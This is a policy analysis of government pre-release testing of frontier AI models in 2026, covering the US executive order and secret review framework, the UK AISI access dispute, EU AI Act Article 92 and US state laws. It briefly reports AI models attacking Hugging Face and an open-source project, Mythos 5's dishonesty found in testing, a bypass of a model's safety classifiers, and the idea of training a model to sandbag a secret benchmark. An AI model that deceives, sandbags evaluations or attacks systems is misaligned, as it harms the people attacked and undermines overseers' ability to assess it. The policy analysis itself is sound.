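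The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards too, it supports Anthropic's complaint about the ban.

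Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to any later model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, to lend them technical staff and to set aside computing power for their tests. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's June 26 letter, which refers to a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

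OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, 13 days after the limited preview. CAISI had tested the model, and officials had given what Axios' *Scoop* (July 8, 2026) called a green light.

### The framework of August 2026

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials had finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. Officials presented it to companies at the White House on August 4. Nobody was allowed to scan or photograph the document, so even the companies in the room have largely had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the White House had not published the framework by mid-October.

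What outsiders know therefore comes mostly from anonymous attendees. The main account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4.

| | Executive order | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks |
| Open models | No mention | Outside the framework, with no restrictions once released |
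| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review before release, with secure storage and detailed access logs |
| Version supplied | No mention | As close to the public release as possible |
| Who decides or reviews | NSA director decides what is covered | Officials from several agencies review |
| Trusted partners | Government and developer choose together | No known names or criteria |

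The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One person told Axios that the government in effect expects companies to know when they have built such a model. That may work for OpenAI or Anthropic, but a company just behind the leaders could make an honest mistake.

Officials have asked for nearly finished models, so they will probably avoid the weaker checkpoints that outside testers have often received. The request leaves open whether the safeguards should be on. Anthropic's June promises covered both the models and their safeguards so that officials could evaluate each, so at least one developer expects to supply more than the public version.

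Another reported term is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), "employees" seems to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a serious restriction, because companies use unreleased models in their own work, and one of OpenAI's unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But "employees" could equally mean government employees, since Axios mentions the limit alongside secure storage and access logs.

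The framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models. Officials finished the framework within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, so the omission is hard to explain as an oversight.

#### Who joined

Nolan reports that the companies at the August 4 meeting agreed to the arrangement. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft. Forlini's sources mentioned a variety of smaller companies, while Nolan's source remembered only a handful of companies in the room. The agreement may commit the companies to very little, since each submission remains voluntary.

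#### How the NSA and CAISI divide the work

Under the order, the NSA's director decides what is covered. The order does not name CAISI, but it gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST, CAISI's parent body. CAISI did the publicly known testing in June and July, which covered Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6. No published document assigns the NSA to decide which models need review and CAISI to do much of the hands-on work, though that would be the natural division. The reported framework gives the review to officials from several agencies, and the arrangement became even harder to follow in October, when Reuters reported that senior CAISI staff would move to the White House.

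#### Which models have been through it

The known cases all predate the finished framework. They include the Anthropic and OpenAI models and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government that model before release, according to Forlini.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by early September, is the most likely candidate for a full review. It is a closed model, and OpenAI rated its hacking ability as Critical. Axios' September account of the framework mentions Astra's release but no review of it. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted defenders before releasing it to the public, which is the sequence the order describes, but Google may have had its own reasons. Outsiders do not yet know whether any model has completed the new process or whether a review has changed a release.

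### Is it voluntary?

Review is legally voluntary because the order neither requires developers to submit models nor penalises those that decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a weakness because a major developer could stay out and leave a gap in coverage.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, and that the ban on Anthropic's models is an implicit threat to everyone else. The two June cases support this argument to different degrees.

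Anthropic's case is poor evidence that the government punishes companies for staying out of the framework, which did not exist when the ban came. Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks on the approach behind the order, and the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The ban followed a report that the safeguards had been bypassed. A developer might find this more worrying, since a company can cooperate and still have its released model banned in an evening.

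OpenAI's case is better evidence of pressure. The request came 13 days after the ban on Anthropic's models, and OpenAI complied while publicly disagreeing. OpenAI said a limited launch was the best path to a broad one, which implies that it expected a refusal to delay the broad launch or have worse consequences.

Government contracts add to the pressure. According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic since February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk", after a dispute about the terms for using its models on classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Three days after signing the executive order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the agencies that review a model may also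 buy it. A person familiar with the August discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Even without threats, a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that schemes with broad participation tend to become standards everyone is expected to meet. Once the largest developers take part, a company that stays out has to explain its decision to customers, and in court if something goes wrong.

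Review is legally voluntary, but the leading developers have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. The word probably fits smaller companies well enough, because the government has shown little interest in their models.

"Licensing" does not quite describe the process either. A licensing law would normally state the test, set a deadline and let the applicant appeal. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, and that even the administration did not seem to know. Developers may bear the burdens of a licensing system with few of its protections.

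Some of the critics object to the lack of rules and would accept a stricter system than the current one. Anthropic objected to the ban but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

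### The NSA's several roles

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. The benchmark could underrate a model, perhaps because refusals lowered its score, and the model would then reach the public without the extra review. It could also overrate a model, which would make defenders wait for a tool that was never especially dangerous.

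Other testers, including UK AISI, also write and grade their own tests. But UK AISI publishes many of its results, and its findings do not give any product a legal label. The director must consult other agencies, which may catch some errors, though they all belong to the same administration. The developer, which knows the model best, may not see the assessment.

A second conflict comes from the NSA's two missions. Protecting government systems gives it reason to want flaws patched, but its intelligence work can depend on unpatched flaws. Under the order, the government could have a covered model for a month before the trusted partners who would use it for repairs. The order sets up a clearinghouse, with the NSA's participation, to find flaws and coordinate patches, but it does not require the NSA to report the flaws it finds while reviewing a model. Any such rule in the framework is not public.

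Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led system. She argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The case for the NSA is that few organisations know as much about how skilled attackers work, and a civilian agency would have to borrow this knowledge anyway. CAISI already does so through the TRAINS Taskforce, which suggests the NSA could advise on the benchmark without deciding which models are covered.

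Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may hesitate to send an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and that their governments may object. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of several companies' best models would be an attractive target for hackers.

### Who is chosen and who is left out

Ropes & Gray warns that the choice of partners could give some companies the best models before their competitors. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 unnamed customers, Trahan complained that appointees in Washington were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law, process or oversight.

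The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which an administration abuses the selection of trusted partners by secretly approving its own party's national committee before an election and refusing the other party. Nothing suggests that this has happened. The developer also has a part in the selection and could object to a plainly political choice, but it may not want to argue if it wants its next model cleared.

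There is some reason to keep partners' names secret, since an attacker who wanted the model would otherwise know whom to target. But the criteria could still be public.

Smaller developers have a different complaint about the preview, which largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some companies that saw nothing of the framework may decline to take part because they know too little about it.

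A small developer left out of the process avoids a month of review, which may help it catch up. But makers of open models told Nolan they feared customers would come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. That preference seems more likely among banks, hospitals and public agencies, which tend to choose suppliers cautiously.

Excluding open models also limits how much the framework can improve security. Chinese developers were never likely to submit the open models that most worry US officials. Open models have been catching up with closed ones within months, so reviewing closed models gives defenders some time but does not control what attackers eventually get.

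### Secrecy and speed

The administration has a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid the label. A published threshold would also show foreign governments which hacking skills the NSA considers dangerous.

This reasoning does not apply to the rest of the framework. A developer's rivals would gain little from learning which office to contact, how long each step takes or what happens when a company disagrees with a finding. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which states the policy without giving a reason for it.

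Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Opposition has also come from the political right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy.

A better argument for the informal approach is that it is fast. Mythos Preview appeared in April, the order in June and the framework in August. By September, Congress had still not passed a law on incidents involving frontier models, and a law written in 2026 might be a poor fit for the models of 2027. Officials and OpenAI also took GPT-5.6 from a limited preview to a full release in less than half the 30 days that the order allows for government access alone.

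That pace may be hard to keep up. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the partial return of Mythos 5 required intense, daily talks between Anthropic and the government. Senior officials can hold such talks with two companies at a time, but not with every developer that has a strong model. Written rules would save time in later cases, and publishing them would not lengthen any review.

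### What the Federation of American Scientists proposes

On October 9, the Federation published two proposed changes that would keep the order's basic design. The Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud computing services.

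This would add outside experts to a process that now relies on the agencies' own. The assessment would be more independent of developers than of the government, because the centres get much of their work from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that found fault with the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its main customer. The extra step would also take time, though the Federation considers the delay manageable. The whole review can last at most 30 days, so the assessors would probably have to check the benchmark in advance and look at individual models only in doubtful cases.

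The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software. A company that was turned down could then check whether it met them, and favouritism would be easier to spot. This proposal has fewer drawbacks than the other, since it reveals nothing about the benchmark or the models.

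Published criteria would also show whether an allied government can be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that this was unclear when the framework was finished. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond.

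## Can other governments require early access, or only ask for it?

Britain can only ask for early access to models, though its institute has published the most detailed results on unreleased ones. The European Union can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, but this power applies mainly to models already on sale. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois give officials no right to test a model.

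UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill, and only legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Goodwill had already failed by 2024, when a committee of MPs found that the institute could not get some developers' models for pre-release testing, although the companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit to allow it, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

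By the summer of 2026 the arrangement seemed to be working better. On July 8 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The same week, a parliamentary committee cited the recent US restrictions as a sign that foreign powers could cut Britain off from key technologies (Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026)).

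### The dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, less than eight weeks after Narayan's evidence. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let UK AISI test the model first, while giving access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not respond to ITPro's questions. The Cabinet Office replied on the record but did not deny the story. It said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release.

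Nobody has publicly explained why UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. At launch, Anthropic limited the model to selected American organisations because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. But UK AISI got to test Mythos 5 despite similar restrictions, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The timing also raises the possibility that Anthropic was reacting to the institute's account of Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project, published four weeks earlier. No evidence connects the decision to that account, and in October Anthropic published its own harsh assessment of the attack.

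UK AISI eventually got the model, and its October study of simulated attacks included Mythos 5.1 with the classifiers off. But it had missed the chance to test it before launch, when Anthropic could still have changed the model or its safeguards in response to the findings.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior US official defended the request to Politico, saying that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that neither company confirmed the request.

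If the official's claim is true, American testers must have finished with Astra before the British tested it in August. A rule that the United States goes first can also prevent Britain from testing a model before release, even if no one refuses it access. If a developer sets aside three weeks for government testing and the American review takes all three, the British testers can't start until release day.

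The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter.

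The government confirmed part of this account the next day. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that Britain had worked with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He also confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon. He did not mention a White House request or its withdrawal. Ministers rarely negotiate to keep access that is not under threat, so the statement supports the press reports. But the only model he named is made by Google, and the reported request did not cover Google.

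### What MPs recommended

Pressure for a law was already growing. In a letter dated September 4, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). On October 13 the business and trade committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with UK AISI, then heard from the institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

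The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identifies ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the "lack of statutory powers for model access". It recommends ways to close each one. The MPs praise UK AISI's work but point out that it is not a regulator. They write that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee pre-release access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

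Several of the other gaps affect how useful a right of access would be. Britain has no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, and too few controls on how companies use unreleased models themselves. With only a right of access, the institute could discover that a model was dangerous but be unable to stop its release. Access would still be useful, because the government could warn hospitals and power companies, but the committee is right to treat the powers as a set.

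The committee doesn't expect a single law to be enough. It suggests combining targeted legislation with a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

### The government's position

The government was already seeking some new powers when the report appeared. On October 19 it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, and reported that detailed rules and a consultation would follow.

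Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. By her account, ministers would gain wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

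Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would be poorly suited to securing early access. A developer becomes a critical supplier because an essential service uses its model, usually after the model has been released. The power might cover the developer's next version, but it would not cover a company that supplies no essential services in Britain.

In public, ministers kept their options open through the autumn. On September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On October 12, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone.

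In December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called on developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before commercial release, and said this should become an established requirement, as it is in aviation and medicine. She contrasted UK AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year, about 25,000 times as much, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

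The next day, December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it imposed one. Officials also feared that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain set up a new regulator, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Reynolds argued that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026).

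The British government prefers an international agreement. It wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. It says it could still introduce its own protections before those talks end.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power that Britain lacks. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. A systemic risk is a danger from the most capable models that could affect the whole Union.

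The Commission can then require access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may appoint outside experts to do the testing. In its request, it must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

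Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

#### Unreleased models

The Act's main weakness for early testing is that it covers models that developers place on the EU market, wherever they are based, but excludes research, testing and development before that point. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk threshold, so the Commission should often know that a powerful model is coming. However, this notice does not give it a clear right to test the model before launch. Pre-release testing in Europe instead falls to developers and, for those that have signed the EU Code, usually also to independent evaluators they engage.

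The Commission would have a better case for requiring early access to a new variant of a model already on sale. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from the same initial training run as one model with one life cycle, so an unreleased update could belong to a model that the Commission already has the power to evaluate. A developer would probably dispute this in court, and the Commission still could not evaluate a model trained from scratch until its release.

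#### Less-restricted versions

The wording of Article 92 is probably broad enough to cover helpful-only models and switched-off classifiers, though it mentions neither, since it allows access to source code, which is at least as intrusive as access to a model without its filters. A developer would also struggle to argue that an EU test of Fable 5.2 had to leave the public safeguards on, because the Commission must evaluate "the model" and Mythos 5.2 is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted.

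It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer train a helpful-only version that did not already exist, because a right of access to a model may not include a right to order a new one. Anthropic already produces such versions during training, and OpenAI made one for its Astra tests, so the question may not arise with either company.

### ENISA and access for defence

The Commission can use Article 92 to check a developer's compliance or investigate a systemic risk, but not to obtain a tool for finding flaws in European networks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed such a tool and has no power of its own to demand a model, so it had to get Mythos from Anthropic on the company's terms. It lost access after the US export order in June.

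Europe's legal powers would have helped little even if they had covered defensive use. The EU might have fined Anthropic for obeying its own government's order, but a fine would not have restored access.

### American state laws

All three state laws give officials documents about models rather than access to the models. California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

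| Law | Takes effect | What developers must provide | Official right to test a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar disclosures, and annual independent audits from 2028 | None |

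Two of SB 53's smaller provisions come closest to early access. A large developer has to tell the public how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model. It also has to send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, which may include unreleased ones. Officials can therefore learn that a company had no outside testing, or that it is worried about an internal model, but they cannot test the model themselves.

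The Illinois audits go further, because an auditor may need to examine a model to judge whether the company kept its promises. But the auditor works under a contract with the company. Developers also now release major models every few weeks, so an annual audit would usually come too late to influence a particular release.

### Would compulsion work better?

The best reason to give a government the legal power to require early access is that access would be more reliable. In September 2026 Britain's testers lost early access to one model, and reportedly to others, although they had not broken any agreement. A government that plans its cyber defences around early warning needs to know that it will get that warning. A statute would also give a developer a legal obligation to cite if its own government made a request like the one reported in September, although the developer might still choose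 to do what the US government wanted.

A legal duty would also be fairer, because it would remove the advantage of refusing early access, at least among companies that sell in the same market. Under a voluntary system, the companies that cooperate take on embarrassment and extra work, while a competitor can decline and launch sooner. The public knows a great deal about Mythos 5's dishonesty because Anthropic allowed the institute to test it. A less open company might have a better reputation even though its model is worse.

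A power to require early access would also make testers less dependent on the companies they judge. Other evaluators will have noticed that an exclusion followed the report on Mythos 5, even if the two had nothing to do with each other.

However, much of what made UK AISI's access valuable would be hard to require by law. In 2025 OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of unreleased safeguards and met its testers about once a week. A law that requires a company to hand over a model by a certain date cannot easily make an engineer volunteer that a particular filter has always been fragile. Companies that face a regulator tend to send answers through their lawyers, and may provide only what the law lists.

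Writing the list would also be difficult. A law would have to define whether testers examine only the base model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access, as eWeek points out. It would also have to specify which safeguards should be off, which Executive Order 14409 leaves open. A very detailed law would quickly become outdated. For example, one written in 2023 might have guaranteed access to a chat window but not to agents.

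Voluntary cooperation is probably faster than a formal demand. UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. A formal demand needs a legal basis, a deadline and time for objections, and a company that wanted to delay could go to court. However, a voluntary system is fast only when the developer is willing, and a formal demand might have been quicker for Mythos 5.1.

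Voluntary cooperation also has limits, since even at its best it has not given the institute information about how developers train their leading models. A government that fears legislation would reduce the depth of its access should consider how much access it has now.

Article 92 combines the two approaches. Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards. Britain could likewise let UK AISI keep working by agreement and let another body require access only when a developer refuses. Engineers could still speak freely to the institute's scientists, who could not fine them. Companies would want rules on what the institute could pass to that body, and some might share less anyway. But September's events weaken the argument that Britain should avoid a law to protect its access, since it had no such law when it lost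 access.

### One country's law and another country's developer

Reynolds has a better argument about jurisdiction. The companies that build most of the leading models are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, as the MPs' report acknowledges. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both are right, since a country can make testing a condition of sale, but the developer can then decide to sell there later or not at all.

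There is little evidence on how often this happens. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so a testing requirement cannot explain its 7%. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher, despite the AI Act and much stricter digital rules overall. This suggests that a British law would delay some models, but gives little support to the fear that Britain would lose them altogether. The comparison is imperfect, because a compulsory test before release would burden developers more than the Commission's current powers do.

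A condition of sale also gives only limited protection. Suppose a developer launches a model in the United States on March 1 and holds it back from Britain until UK AISI has finished its tests on April 1. Criminals abroad could use the model against British hospitals throughout March, while British defenders would have no access to it. To protect against hacking, early access has to come before the model's first release anywhere in the world, and only the developer's home government has much control over the timing of that release. A law based on sales would not cover a model that a company kept for its own staff, either.

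Two countries' laws could also conflict directly. If the US Commerce Department barred a company from giving a model to foreigners, as it did in June, and British law required the company to hand the model over, the company would have to break one of the laws or leave the British market, and it would almost certainly obey the US government.

Any government can test an open-weight model without permission once it is published, but publication cannot be undone, so testing beforehand matters most for these models. Metreweli's proposal includes them. Their makers are mostly Chinese companies, and Britain would find it even harder to enforce a statute against them than against American companies.

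### Sharing results among allies

Most governments will never get early access of their own, and giving it to all of them would not be practical. The international network of testing bodies has ten members. If each took the EU Code's 20 business days in turn, testing would delay a model's release by 40 weeks. Testing in parallel would avoid that delay, but the developer would have to support ten teams and secure ten sets of accounts with access to a version of the model without its safeguards. A few capable teams could test the model and share the results with the other governments.

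CAISI and UK AISI already test some models jointly, and several institutes, including the American one, use the British institute's testing software, Inspect. Shared software makes results easier to compare and repeat. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) also cites the institute's relationships with counterparts abroad as part of the answer to cross-border risks.

A government that receives only another country's test results cannot check whether the testers used the right version of the model, or ask them to try an attack on the kind of power grid it uses. The country with access might hold back its most sensitive findings, particularly if its spies could use the flaws. Britain's cyber bill would also limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper. If that limit applied to test results,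 it would exclude Japan, which has its own institute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the dispute that UK AISI should rely less on early access, by supporting Britain's private testing companies and developing ways to verify developers' claims. The institute would then be useful even when an American company denied it access. Britain would still have reason to negotiate for early access, because these measures would not replace the warning it gets from testing models before release. The G20 includes both the United States and China, whose companies build most of the models concerned, but the talks will take place in 2027, probably after the next models arrive.
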